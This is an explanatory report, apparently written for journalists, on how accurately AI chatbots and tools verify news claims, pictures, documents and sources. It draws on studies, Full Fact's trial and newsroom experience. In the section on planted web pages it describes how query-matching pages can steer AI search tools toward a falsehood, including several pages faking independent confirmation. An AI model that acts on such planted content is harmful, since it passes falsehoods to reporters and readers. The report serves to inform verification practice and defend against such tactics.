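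This test is closer to checking a new lead than the PolitiFact test was, because the events were only hours old. But the BBC had already established and published the facts, so the chatbots had to find an article, whereas the tram reporter has to find out whether something happened at all. When nothing has been published about an event, as with the tram test, the main danger is that the chatbot will answer from a source about something similar.

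### Why the headline figures differ

News reports about these tests often quote a single percentage, and the choice of percentage can change the story completely. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by Forum AI, which had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Several other tests also support two very different headlines:

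| Test | Stricter definition of failure | Broader definition of failure |
|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | 7% did not challenge the false story | About 25% did not fully debunk it |
| ISD | 12% could seriously mislead a voter | 28% were misleading or incomplete |
| EBU and BBC | 20% had major accuracy problems | 45% had at least one significant problem |
| Forum AI, election answers | 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |

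The stricter figures are more useful for judging whether a tool gives wrong verdicts, while the broader ones are more useful to a reporter who plans to rely on the tool's explanations and links.

Refusals can also raise a failure rate. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal wastes a reporter's time but doesn't put a falsehood into print.

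The choice of questions makes it hard to follow progress over time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025 and a little over 28% in January 2026. The August 2026 rate for Western chatbots was lower still, at 24%, but these rates are not directly comparable because the claims and chatbots changed between the audits, and the last one covered only pro-China claims. The January audit used just ten false claims, so one unusually hard claim could have shifted the result noticeably.

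Products with the same brand name can perform very differently. In the PolitiFact test, GPT-4o Search scored 0.76 and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini Search, scored 0.57. The amount of reasoning also matters. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% for 16 correct answers out of 16 at a high reasoning setting and 8.0% at the minimal one. Companies often reserve their larger models and longer reasoning for paying customers, so results for a paid service may be a poor guide to the free one.

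Researchers also often test a model through developer access, which can bypass the search tools and instructions built into the public app. DeVerna and colleagues did this, whereas NewsGuard entered its questions into the chatbots by hand. A newsroom should therefore look for tests of the product its reporters use.

The grading method can change the result. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. One automatic checker flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported by the evidence, and another flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7% of claims. Financial claims had the highest unsupported rate with either checker, so the comparison between subjects is more trustworthy than the percentages.

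### When fact-checkers themselves might disagree

Human judgement affects the scores too, because most tests treat one organisation's verdict as the correct answer. In the definitions of PolitiFact's labels that DeVerna and colleagues gave the models, a half-true claim is partly accurate but leaves out important details, while a mostly false one contains some truth but ignores critical facts. Two experienced fact-checkers could agree on every fact about a claim and still disagree about whether a missing fact is important or critical.

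To interpret a model's accuracy score, a newsroom would need to know how often professional fact-checkers agree with each other on the same claims. If two fact-checkers chose the same label for 80 claims out of 100, a model that matched one of them on 80 might be as good as the other, even though it would be marked wrong on the other 20.

The number of labels matters for the same reason. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, an old model, matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the researchers reduced them to true or false. On the six-label scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for true claims to 47% for mostly true ones. In DeVerna and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o Search with the database correctly labelled only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, apparently because it labelled most of the others "false". Few editors would mind that mistake, but six-label accuracy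 gives it the same weight as calling a true claim false, which is far more serious.

The answer key used to score an AI system is sometimes wrong. If a test had used PolitiFact's original assessment to score the sentence about physics and the Nobel Prize ceremony, Caulfield's AI system would have lost a point even though it had the order right.

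## Can AI tell whether a person, document or image is genuine?

AI is much better at exposing fakes than at proving that something is genuine. It may find an older copy of a picture, an image generator's watermark or an impossible date in a letter, and any one of these can be enough to expose a fake. If it finds nothing, the item could still be a careful forgery.

Genuine items can also mislead. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) treats where an item came from and whether claims about what it shows are true as separate questions. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Even if the photograph is genuine, it doesn't show that the missile was Iranian, and The New York Times had to ask experts about the fragment. Similarly, the tram memo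 could be authentic even if the manager who wrote it was wrong about the brake.

### Tracing a picture to its origin

Reverse image search works much like the embedding search for documents. The software turns a picture into a vector or a shorter code called a fingerprint, then looks for pictures with similar codes, so it can find cropped or shrunken copies. If a copy predates an event, the picture can't show that event, but finding no older copy doesn't prove that the picture is new.

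Caulfield's overnight agent could also identify altered pictures. One of the 82 photographs showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent found a 2023 press photograph of him in a checked skirt on a film set in Melbourne. The paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and a white car matched in both pictures, so someone had added the dress. Many of the other checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Caulfield judged the results himself and gives no count of errors, so they show what an agent can do without measuring its reliability.

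To work out where someone took a picture, an AI system looks for signs, buildings and landscape features, then suggests places to compare with maps and satellite images. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a contest with 50 news items, most of them about attacks and explosions. The system searches the web for each item's title and description, picks representative frames from the video and transcribes the sound. GPT-4o then compares the place, date and event in the search results with the frames. Judging by the contest's sample answers, outside evidence could confirm the place for about 70% of the items, but the time for only 30%. Time is harder to confirm because a street can look the same on different days.

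Some of the system's settings would be too imprecise for a reporter. It treats dates less than a month apart as agreeing, so it would match a brake test on 12 March with one on 19 March. It also shrinks frames to about 256 by 256 pixels, which could make a tram's number unreadable. Because the search starts from the caption, a false caption can lead the system to collect reports about the wrong event.

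### Full Fact's 2026 trial

Many reporters will skip these steps and ask a chatbot about a picture. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how chatbots answer such questions. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. They asked the same question again after publication. In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given after.

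Full Fact's list often groups several models' wrong answers to one question as a single error. The 33 errors before publication include 60 wrong answers, 23 of them from Grok. At least 27 of the 33 concerned images or footage:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an AI-generated or edited picture or video as real | 14 | A fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight |
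| Giving real footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 | A gas explosion in Russia described as a fire in Belfast |
| Mistaking fiction or a video game for real footage | 2 | A scene from an Egyptian television series described as an Israeli soldier |
| Calling real footage AI-generated | 1 | A 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates |

Some of the wrong answers included very specific details. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT gave a date, a street in Tel Aviv and the name of an Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the video first. Chatbots also made errors about text. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

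Publishing the fact-checks helped, and every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the correct answer afterwards. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still classified a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the claim that he wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the trial's error rate is unknown. Sixty wrong answers would be a very bad result out of 200 and a good one out of 5,000.

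OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app. It also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a post has to guess from the question. This may be why, when asked about a fake picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale. Reporters should upload the file itself.

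Google also objected to Full Fact's use of developer access and said that the Gemini models were out of date. It said the chatbot "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online where Gemini could find them, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini would handle a picture that nobody has checked. The complaint about old models is fair for the two 2.5 versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was from Google's latest generation when Full Fact published its results, and it still contributed to seven of the 33 errors. X did not respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

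### Detecting AI-generated pictures and sound

AI-generated material now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Software detects it in two main ways. Some image generators add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID. The watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that a matching detector can read. Other detectors are models trained on real and generated files to recognise small flaws that generators leave. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a general-purpose LLM may miss flaws that specialised detectors would find.

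A watermark is strong evidence that someone used AI, but may not show what they changed. Caulfield found a SynthID watermark in a picture of someone fastening a back brace on John F. Kennedy. The watermark didn't show whether AI had made the whole picture or edited part of it. Kennedy did wear a back brace, although the picture was false evidence of it. The lack of a watermark proves very little, because many generators don't add one.

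*What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how detection tools handled two photographs of Senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. The tools identified a viral picture of him on life support as fake because it contained a watermark. When his office released a real photograph a few days later, some tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine, so people could still call it a fake. The transit agency could likewise dismiss a genuine video of the tram as AI-generated, and a detector couldn't prove the agency wrong.

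Journalists at a June 2026 workshop said that a 70% confidence rating was little help and they would prefer a clear yes or no. A yes or no would be easier to use, but it would hide how much a result depends on the mix of pictures a newsroom receives. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-generated pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 250 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, it will flag 225 of those and about 38 real ones, so about 86% of the flagged pictures will be AI-generated. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-generated, it will flag 18 of those and 49 real ones, so the share falls to about 27%. A newsroom that checks viral posts can therefore trust the same warning much more than one that checks pictures from its regular photographers.

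A detector's actual error rates also depend on the generator and on whether someone has compressed or edited the file. New generators can leave flaws that a detector has never encountered. Princeton CITP's guide lists many tools as a starting point, but the centre hasn't independently tested all of them. Synthetic voices are similarly difficult to detect over the telephone, where a poor connection can remove some of the traces. Malachy Browne of The New York Times expects visual and audio verification to become "extremely challenging", according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*.

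### Signed provenance records

Another approach is to record a picture's provenance from the start. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for this, with support from Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and several newsrooms. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. It stores the hash in a record called a manifest, which can also include details such as the time and the device, and then signs the manifest with a secret key. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes.

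To check the picture, software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks that the signature is valid and backed by a trusted organisation. If these checks pass, the reporter knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed the data since. This doesn't prove the scene was real, because someone could use the camera to photograph a fake picture on a good screen and the signature would still be valid.

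Very few pictures have such a record. By July 2026, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, had found one in only 15 of 6,845 images from the web (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen of the records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and another's data had changed after signing, which often happens when a website compresses its pictures. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, the council four, Adobe three and Canva two, and none had a camera maker's signature. OpenAI uses these records to label AI-generated images, so in this small sample they were more useful for identifying AI images than for authenticating photographs.

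However, cameras that sign pictures are becoming more common. Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign photo data at the moment of capture. Gregory and colleagues at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Apple's feature could eventually help verify pictures from eyewitnesses, who seldom own professional cameras.

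The records often get lost. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose photo software deleted the manifests until the supplier fixed it. The organisation's publishing system still doesn't support them, so readers never receive them. Armstrong (2025) reported that records at CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, often disappeared or failed verification after passing through its archive. Social media platforms regularly remove them too. C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but membership doesn't guarantee that a platform will keep the records. Reporters should therefore ask a source to send the original file directly, not a copy from a social media post.

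C2PA manifests can also endanger people because they may reveal an anonymous source's location, so some news organisations give photographers in hostile places cameras without C2PA. A newsroom that distrusts every unsigned picture would therefore doubt some pictures from its most dangerous assignments.

### Authenticating documents

A forged letter can be convincing without being sophisticated. Pfefferkorn recalls in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that US Senator Mike Lee posted a fake resignation letter from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Lee deleted the post and said he hadn't known whether the letter was legitimate. Calling the Federal Reserve would have been a better check than examining the letter, however closely.

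For a digital document, software can first read the metadata, such as the author's name, the creation date and the program that made the file. If the tram memo is dated 13 March but the file's creation date is in May, the reporter needs an explanation. It may be innocent, because saving or exporting a document can create a new date. A forger can also edit the metadata. The tram reporter has a photocopy, and the creation date of a scan would show only when the newsroom scanned it.

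An LLM can also check the memo for consistency by listing every date, name, job title and sum and looking for conflicts. Suppose the memo refers to "Wednesday, 12 March". In 2026, 12 March was a Thursday, but in 2025 it was a Wednesday. The reporter should ask about the mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the memo is a forgery, the manager made a slip, or the test took place a year earlier than the reporter assumed.

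Comparing a leaked memo with known originals is usually more informative. If the reporter has twenty genuine memos from the same department, an AI system can compare their reference numbers, abbreviations, layout and wording with those of the leaked one. The reporter should get these originals independently of the person who supplied the leak, who could have forged them too. A mismatch isn't proof of forgery, since real offices use old templates and make typing errors. A match is also weak evidence, since a forger can use an LLM to help imitate the style as well as the format.

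An AI system may misunderstand the significance of an authentic document. In Full Fact's trial, Grok cited an unrelated Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that preparations for an office called Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham was elected as an MP. Checking the notice's letterhead or metadata would not have exposed the error.

### False experts and invented journalists

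To verify a person, a reporter needs to establish whether someone with this name and these qualifications exists, and whether the reporter is in contact with that person. AI can help a great deal with the first question. It can search professional registers, publications and staff lists, find earlier uses of a profile picture, and flag a biography that lists two full-time jobs at the same time. But an impostor who uses a real engineer's name would pass all these checks.

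An invented person can also have a long record online. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes a 2026 investigation by the news site Futurism into a company, run by three Australian brothers, that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company had published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, and Futurism found that many of these authors had fabricated credentials. After Futurism contacted the company, dozens of profiles and articles disappeared, and the company later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people".

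An AI system asked about one of these authors might have found a biography, a portrait and hundreds of articles, all from one company, and concluded that the author was an established journalist. To check a freelancer or an expert, a reporter needs at least one record that the person couldn't have created, such as confirmation from a university or a former editor. The reporter also has to find that source's contact details independently, because AI can produce a convincing website for an organisation that doesn't exist.

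Schellmann and colleagues ask how reporters can be sure that the person on a phone or Zoom call is who they say they are. AI can't yet provide that certainty. The tram reporter could meet the caller in person, ask about details that only someone at the test would know, and compare the answers with records the caller hasn't seen. Before searching for the caller's name with an AI tool, the reporter has to consider whether the search could expose a confidential source.

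### Publications and planted web pages

AI systems also have to judge which publications to trust. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs rate outlets' factual accuracy as low, mixed or high, by comparing their ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Given only the outlet's name, GPT-3.5 matched 51% of the website's ratings and Llama 3 70B matched 56.5%, both below the 57% they would have matched by rating every outlet "high".

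GPT-3.5 also underrated reliable outlets. When it gave an outlet a low rating, Media Bias/Fact Check agreed only 26% of the time. The researchers got much better results by asking it 18 questions about each outlet, such as what stance the outlet takes on public figures, and training a simple classifier on the answers. The classifier matched 80.6% of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Across the study, the models did better with popular outlets and with American ones.

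These models are old, and newer ones with web search may do better. But a small local newspaper would still have little written about it, and it may be the only outlet covering the tram. Ratings can also go out of date. The publications the Australian brothers bought had been legitimate, so a model trained before the sale might have recommended them afterwards. Even an accurate rating describes an outlet's overall record, so a reporter still has to check the individual claim.

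Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can exploit how AI systems search. Retrieval favours passages that closely match the query, and there may be very few pages about an obscure event. A page titled "Did the city's new tram fail its brake test in March 2026?" could easily rank first in a reporter's search, whoever wrote it. Several planted sites that repeat the same answer could then look like independent confirmation.

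A website can influence chatbots' answers without trying to deceive anyone. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation into a one-person website that became an important source for chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections. The site had no malicious intent, but its format suited LLMs, and some of its errors appeared in their answers. ChatGPT cited the site far less often after the Post asked about it. Copilot's references fell after the article appeared, while citations by Anthropic's models increased. Chua points out that a propagandist no longer needs to build an audience if an AI system treats their site as a good source and passes its content to millions of people.

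Reporters can protect themselves by finding out who runs each linked site and where it got its information. They can also ask the AI tool to answer again without the doubtful site. If the tool then finds no evidence, the claim had only one source.

### Evidence that isn't online

Meghan Herbst, a fact-checker at WIRED, argued in May 2026 that much of the evidence a checker needs is offline or has to be drawn out of people by phone. AI could help considerably with evidence that already exists in physical form. Reuters could use AI to search the Syrian security files, but only after someone had reached and photographed them. In the tram story, AI could draft a request for the test log, but it can't make the agency release the log.

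Other evidence doesn't exist until a reporter asks for it. No search could have found the milder statement that Musa Cerantonio gave The Atlantic's checker, because he hadn't made it yet. A source may also hesitate, ask to go off the record or mention a colleague who knows more, and a good reporter will adjust the next question.

AI can still make these calls more productive. It could search the transit agency's minutes and contracts for the engineers and contractors who were probably at the test. It could also suggest questions and, if the source agrees to be recorded, compare the answers with the documents afterwards. An automated voice could make the calls, which might work for routine questions such as the spelling of a name. It seems much less suitable for an engineer who could lose their job for talking, because they would have to trust a voice that anyone, including the agency, could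 have set up.

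## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors, and does the work still save time?

Newsrooms usually respond to worries about AI errors by promising that a person will review the AI's output before publication. How many errors that person catches depends on what they already know about the subject and on what the tool shows them. The review can also take as much time as the AI saved.

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work this review takes. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist reviews them, and in some newsrooms an editor reviews them too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's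 attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, uses AI to write a short version of each finished article, though it doesn't currently let AI write the articles themselves. The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and three to five minutes to write one by hand. An editor then spends another minute or two on it. If the editor would read a handwritten version anyway, the AI saves the reporter at least a minute per story. If the editor's check is extra work, the slowest reviews take four minutes in total, which is longer than the fastest reporters need to write the text themselves. The paper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day, so saving three minutes on each would free up at most an hour a day across the newsroom.

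These figures are plausible, but nobody timed the work. They also cover headlines and summaries, which are much easier to check than a lead. Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns VG, help fund his research centre, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third newsroom, the local paper Fjell-Ljom.

### Who does the checking

The editor at Bergens Tidende told Trattner that the short versions "almost never" contain hallucinations, though about one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, finds hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content. Trattner thinks both can be right. Summarising one finished article may produce fewer errors than other tasks, and a reporter who knows the material may spot the remaining ones faster, but he can't separate the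 effects of the two.

Office workers report losing a much larger share of the time AI saves them. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees that Trattner cites, nearly 40% of that time went to correcting and redoing AI output. He suggests that in offices the person checking often didn't do the original work and first has to find out what a correct answer would look like.

A reporter verifying a new lead is in the same position. A reporter who has finished the tram article knows that the memo dates the brake test to 12 March and would probably notice if an AI summary gave 21 March. Earlier in the reporting, they are still trying to find out whether the test took place. If the tool reports that the board minutes confirm a failed test, they have no known answer to compare this with, so they have to open the minutes, read the surrounding pages and decide whether "further brake testing" implies a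 failure. That is most of the work they would have done without the tool, which makes the short checking times at Bergens Tidende a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a lead.

Dagbladet's AI manager told reporters that they "must know the story that they put into AI" and must review everything that comes out, according to *The GenAI Catch-22*. This is a good rule for summaries, but reporters checking a lead can't follow the first half because they don't yet know the story. The paper also warns that newsrooms depend on their journalists' expertise to catch AI errors, while heavy use of AI may weaken that expertise. VG, for example, told its journalists to run new ideas through an AI service before discussing them with a colleague. The warning is reasonable, but it is based on 13 interviews, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

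### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that showed how harmful wrong AI fact-checks can be. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%.

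Overall, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did not make people any better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed it fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, so some people seem to have treated "unsure" as partial support. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date and newer models make fewer such errors, but people have not necessarily become better at noticing them.

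In a newer experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged AI answers about three science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a second AI model.

| What the reviewers saw | Average time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
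|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| An AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the averages in the paper. Out of 100 answers, 30 were wrong. The group with AI explanations accepted 86.5 answers and judged 80.8 correctly, so they accepted 5.7 more wrong answers than they caught. Since they either accepted or caught each of the 30 wrong answers, they caught about 12 and accepted about 18. Yet they felt as sure of their judgements as the other groups did.

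This result probably exaggerates the danger of AI explanations. The researchers had instructed the second model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants only that a different AI would check the answers. A model that looks for mistakes should mislead people less. Professional reporters also have more reason to be careful than paid volunteers. Still, many chatbots also follow an answer with a fluent justification.

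Journalists can overlook problems even when they work closely with the text. In a field study in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student journalists used an AI tool to help script 20 of 26 short news videos. An editor traced 11 of the 15 major problems to the tool, which is unsurprising given how often the students used it. Most of the problems concerned tone or clarity, not facts. More strikingly, the students had spoken the faulty lines on camera without objecting. When the editor asked about awkward phrases, a typical reply was "I guess it seemed OK."

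### Evidence before the verdict

Reviewers do better when the tool shows them evidence and leaves the judgement to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe an AI fact-checker they built at Google DeepMind and tested on sentences from Gemini's answers. They picked out the 280 sentences it was least confident about. People recruited online judged 69.3% of these correctly without help, and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations.

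The researchers then separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. When the AI was right, seeing the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have with no help. A newsroom tool could therefore show the relevant passage first and reveal its verdict only after the reporter has made a judgement.

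This benefit may not last. In a later round, after more practice, the participants' unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Experienced fact-checkers might also gain little from such help, although the study did not test any.

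Reviewers often ignore evidence they have to click to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 participants could open the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict, and they mostly named the evidence as the most useful information. They used it less when the AI also gave an explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more also relied more on its explanations, so the people who most needed to read the evidence may have been the least likely to do so.

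In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment, but some of them checked a chatbot's information by asking the same chatbot again. A newsroom that records only whether its reporters checked an answer would count this as a successful check.

A reviewer also needs to know when the tool has no basis for a verdict. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) compared an automatic checker with human judgements on 79 claims. The checker returned "unverifiable" only once, and not for the claim that the researchers had designed to be unverifiable. Yet 13 of the 22 participants preferred to let the AI make the first assessment and then decide for themselves. A reporter who handles a new lead this way could start with a confident verdict on a claim that nobody can yet judge.

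### Checking only what the AI flags

Suppose the tram investigation has grown into a long article with 200 claims, 10 of which are false. An AI tool flags 80% of the false claims and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| True claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flags are right. The other 19 are false alarms, so about 70% of the reporter's checks will find nothing wrong. The two errors the tool missed are among the 173 claims it did not flag.

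A reporter who checks only the 27 flagged claims and judges them all correctly removes 8 of the 10 false claims. This is a large improvement for little work, but the other two false claims go into print. An unflagged claim has about a 1.2% chance of being false, compared with 5% for any claim before the tool ran. The reporter can also make mistakes, such as dismissing a correct flag too quickly after a dozen false alarms in a row. In that case, three false claims go into print.

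The two errors the tool misses may also be in the claims that matter most, because the article depends on new and poorly documented claims, which AI tools handle worst. The paper can print a correction if it gets the year the agency was founded wrong, but if the brake did not fail, the whole story is wrong. The reporter therefore has to check the central claims, and any that could damage someone's reputation, whether or not the tool flags them. Thirty of these extra checks would still leave more than 140 claims unchecked.

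Jain and colleagues tested a similar division of labour. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly by itself. For the 280 sentences (about 15%) on which the AI was least confident, the researchers used the majority verdict of human reviewers instead. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the reviewers could see the AI's evidence. People and AI together did better than either alone. Even with that evidence, nearly 9% of the verdicts were wrong, partly because nobody reviewed the sentences on which the AI was confident but mistaken.

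### When the work saves time

Using the tool saves time if

T + (F × f) + (U × r) < N × m

T is the time needed to run the tool and read its report. F is the number of flagged claims, and f is the time needed to check each one. U is the number of unflagged claims, and r is the time the reporter spends on each. N is the total number of claims, and m is the time needed to check one by hand.

If checking a claim by hand takes 6 minutes, checking all 200 takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The tool would take 30 minutes, and each flagged claim would take 8 because the reporter would also have to work out why the tool flagged it. If the reporter checks only the flagged claims, the total is 30 + (27 × 8) = 246 minutes, or about 4 hours. That saves nearly 16 hours but leaves two false claims in the article, so it can't fairly be compared with a careful check of all 200.

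If the reporter also reads the linked passage for each unflagged claim, the condition becomes

246 + 173r < 1,200

which holds if r is less than about 5.5 minutes. At 2 minutes each, the whole job takes just under 10 hours, half the time of checking by hand. At 6 minutes each, it takes longer than if the reporter had never used the tool. The saving is therefore largest for claims that a reporter can confirm by reading one passage, such as a date in a public report. It disappears when confirming a claim means telephoning an engineer, because the call takes just as long after the tool has given its verdict.

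Newsrooms rarely report all the figures needed to work out whether an AI tool saves time overall. Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* describes Djinn, a tool that finds possible stories in public documents and summarises them. One of its presenters said that it cuts the time journalists spend searching from two hours a day to ten minutes. The journalists still have to verify each story and add context, and the figure doesn't include any time they waste on bad suggestions. If bad suggestions took up more than 110 minutes of a journalist's day, the tool would lose time overall. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from search time alone. In a survey of 448 newsrooms described in Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, efficiency was the most common measure of AI success, and 42% reported saving time.

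The condition also leaves out the consequences of publishing an error. An editor may spend days on the complaints, corrections and legal letters that follow a false accusation against a transit manager, and this work could easily take longer than the 16 hours the reporter saved by checking only the flags.

### Using a second model as a checker

VG's second model is cheap and spares journalists from reading some bad headline suggestions. But its rejection rate of one in six doesn't show how accurate it is, because it may have rejected good headlines or passed misleading ones.

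In the 200-claim example, the first model misses two of the ten false claims. Suppose a second model also misses 20% of false claims, and the reporter checks every claim that either model flags. If the models' errors are independent, both miss the same false claim 4% of the time, which leaves an average of 0.4 misses instead of two. If the second model always misses the same claims as the first, two misses remain. With independent errors, the two models together would also wrongly flag about 36 true claims instead of 19, so the reporter would have more to check.

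Different AI models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more errors in common, so a newsroom that picks the two best models may get less protection than it expects. The title of a study cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), "Nine judges, two effective votes", makes the same point about panels of AI judges.

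Two models can make the same errors because they were trained on much of the same text, or because one company built both from the same earlier model. Unrelated models with web search may also find the same planted page. If they do, their agreement adds no evidence.

A second check works better if it has a narrow task with a definite answer. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) reports that when Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The content of these quotations wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. The newsroom reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. The paper gives no error rates from before or after this change.

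Ordinary software could do this job more reliably by searching the source for the exact words and flagging any quotation it can't find. It would raise false alarms when an editor has shortened a quotation or corrected its punctuation, but it wouldn't accept a plausible paraphrase, as language models tend to. Vold and a fellow editor at the paper also prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules can do the job.

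### Where review failed in published work

AI errors get past newsroom review. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used detection software to identify articles that AI had probably written, at least in part. These were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than articles the software attributed to people. The software found AI-generated text more often in small local outlets, which may have fewer editors, so AI may not be the only reason for the difference.

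Individual cases show more clearly where the review broke down. Press Gazette keeps a list of them in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The list can't show how often review fails, because errors that an editor catches before publication seldom become public.

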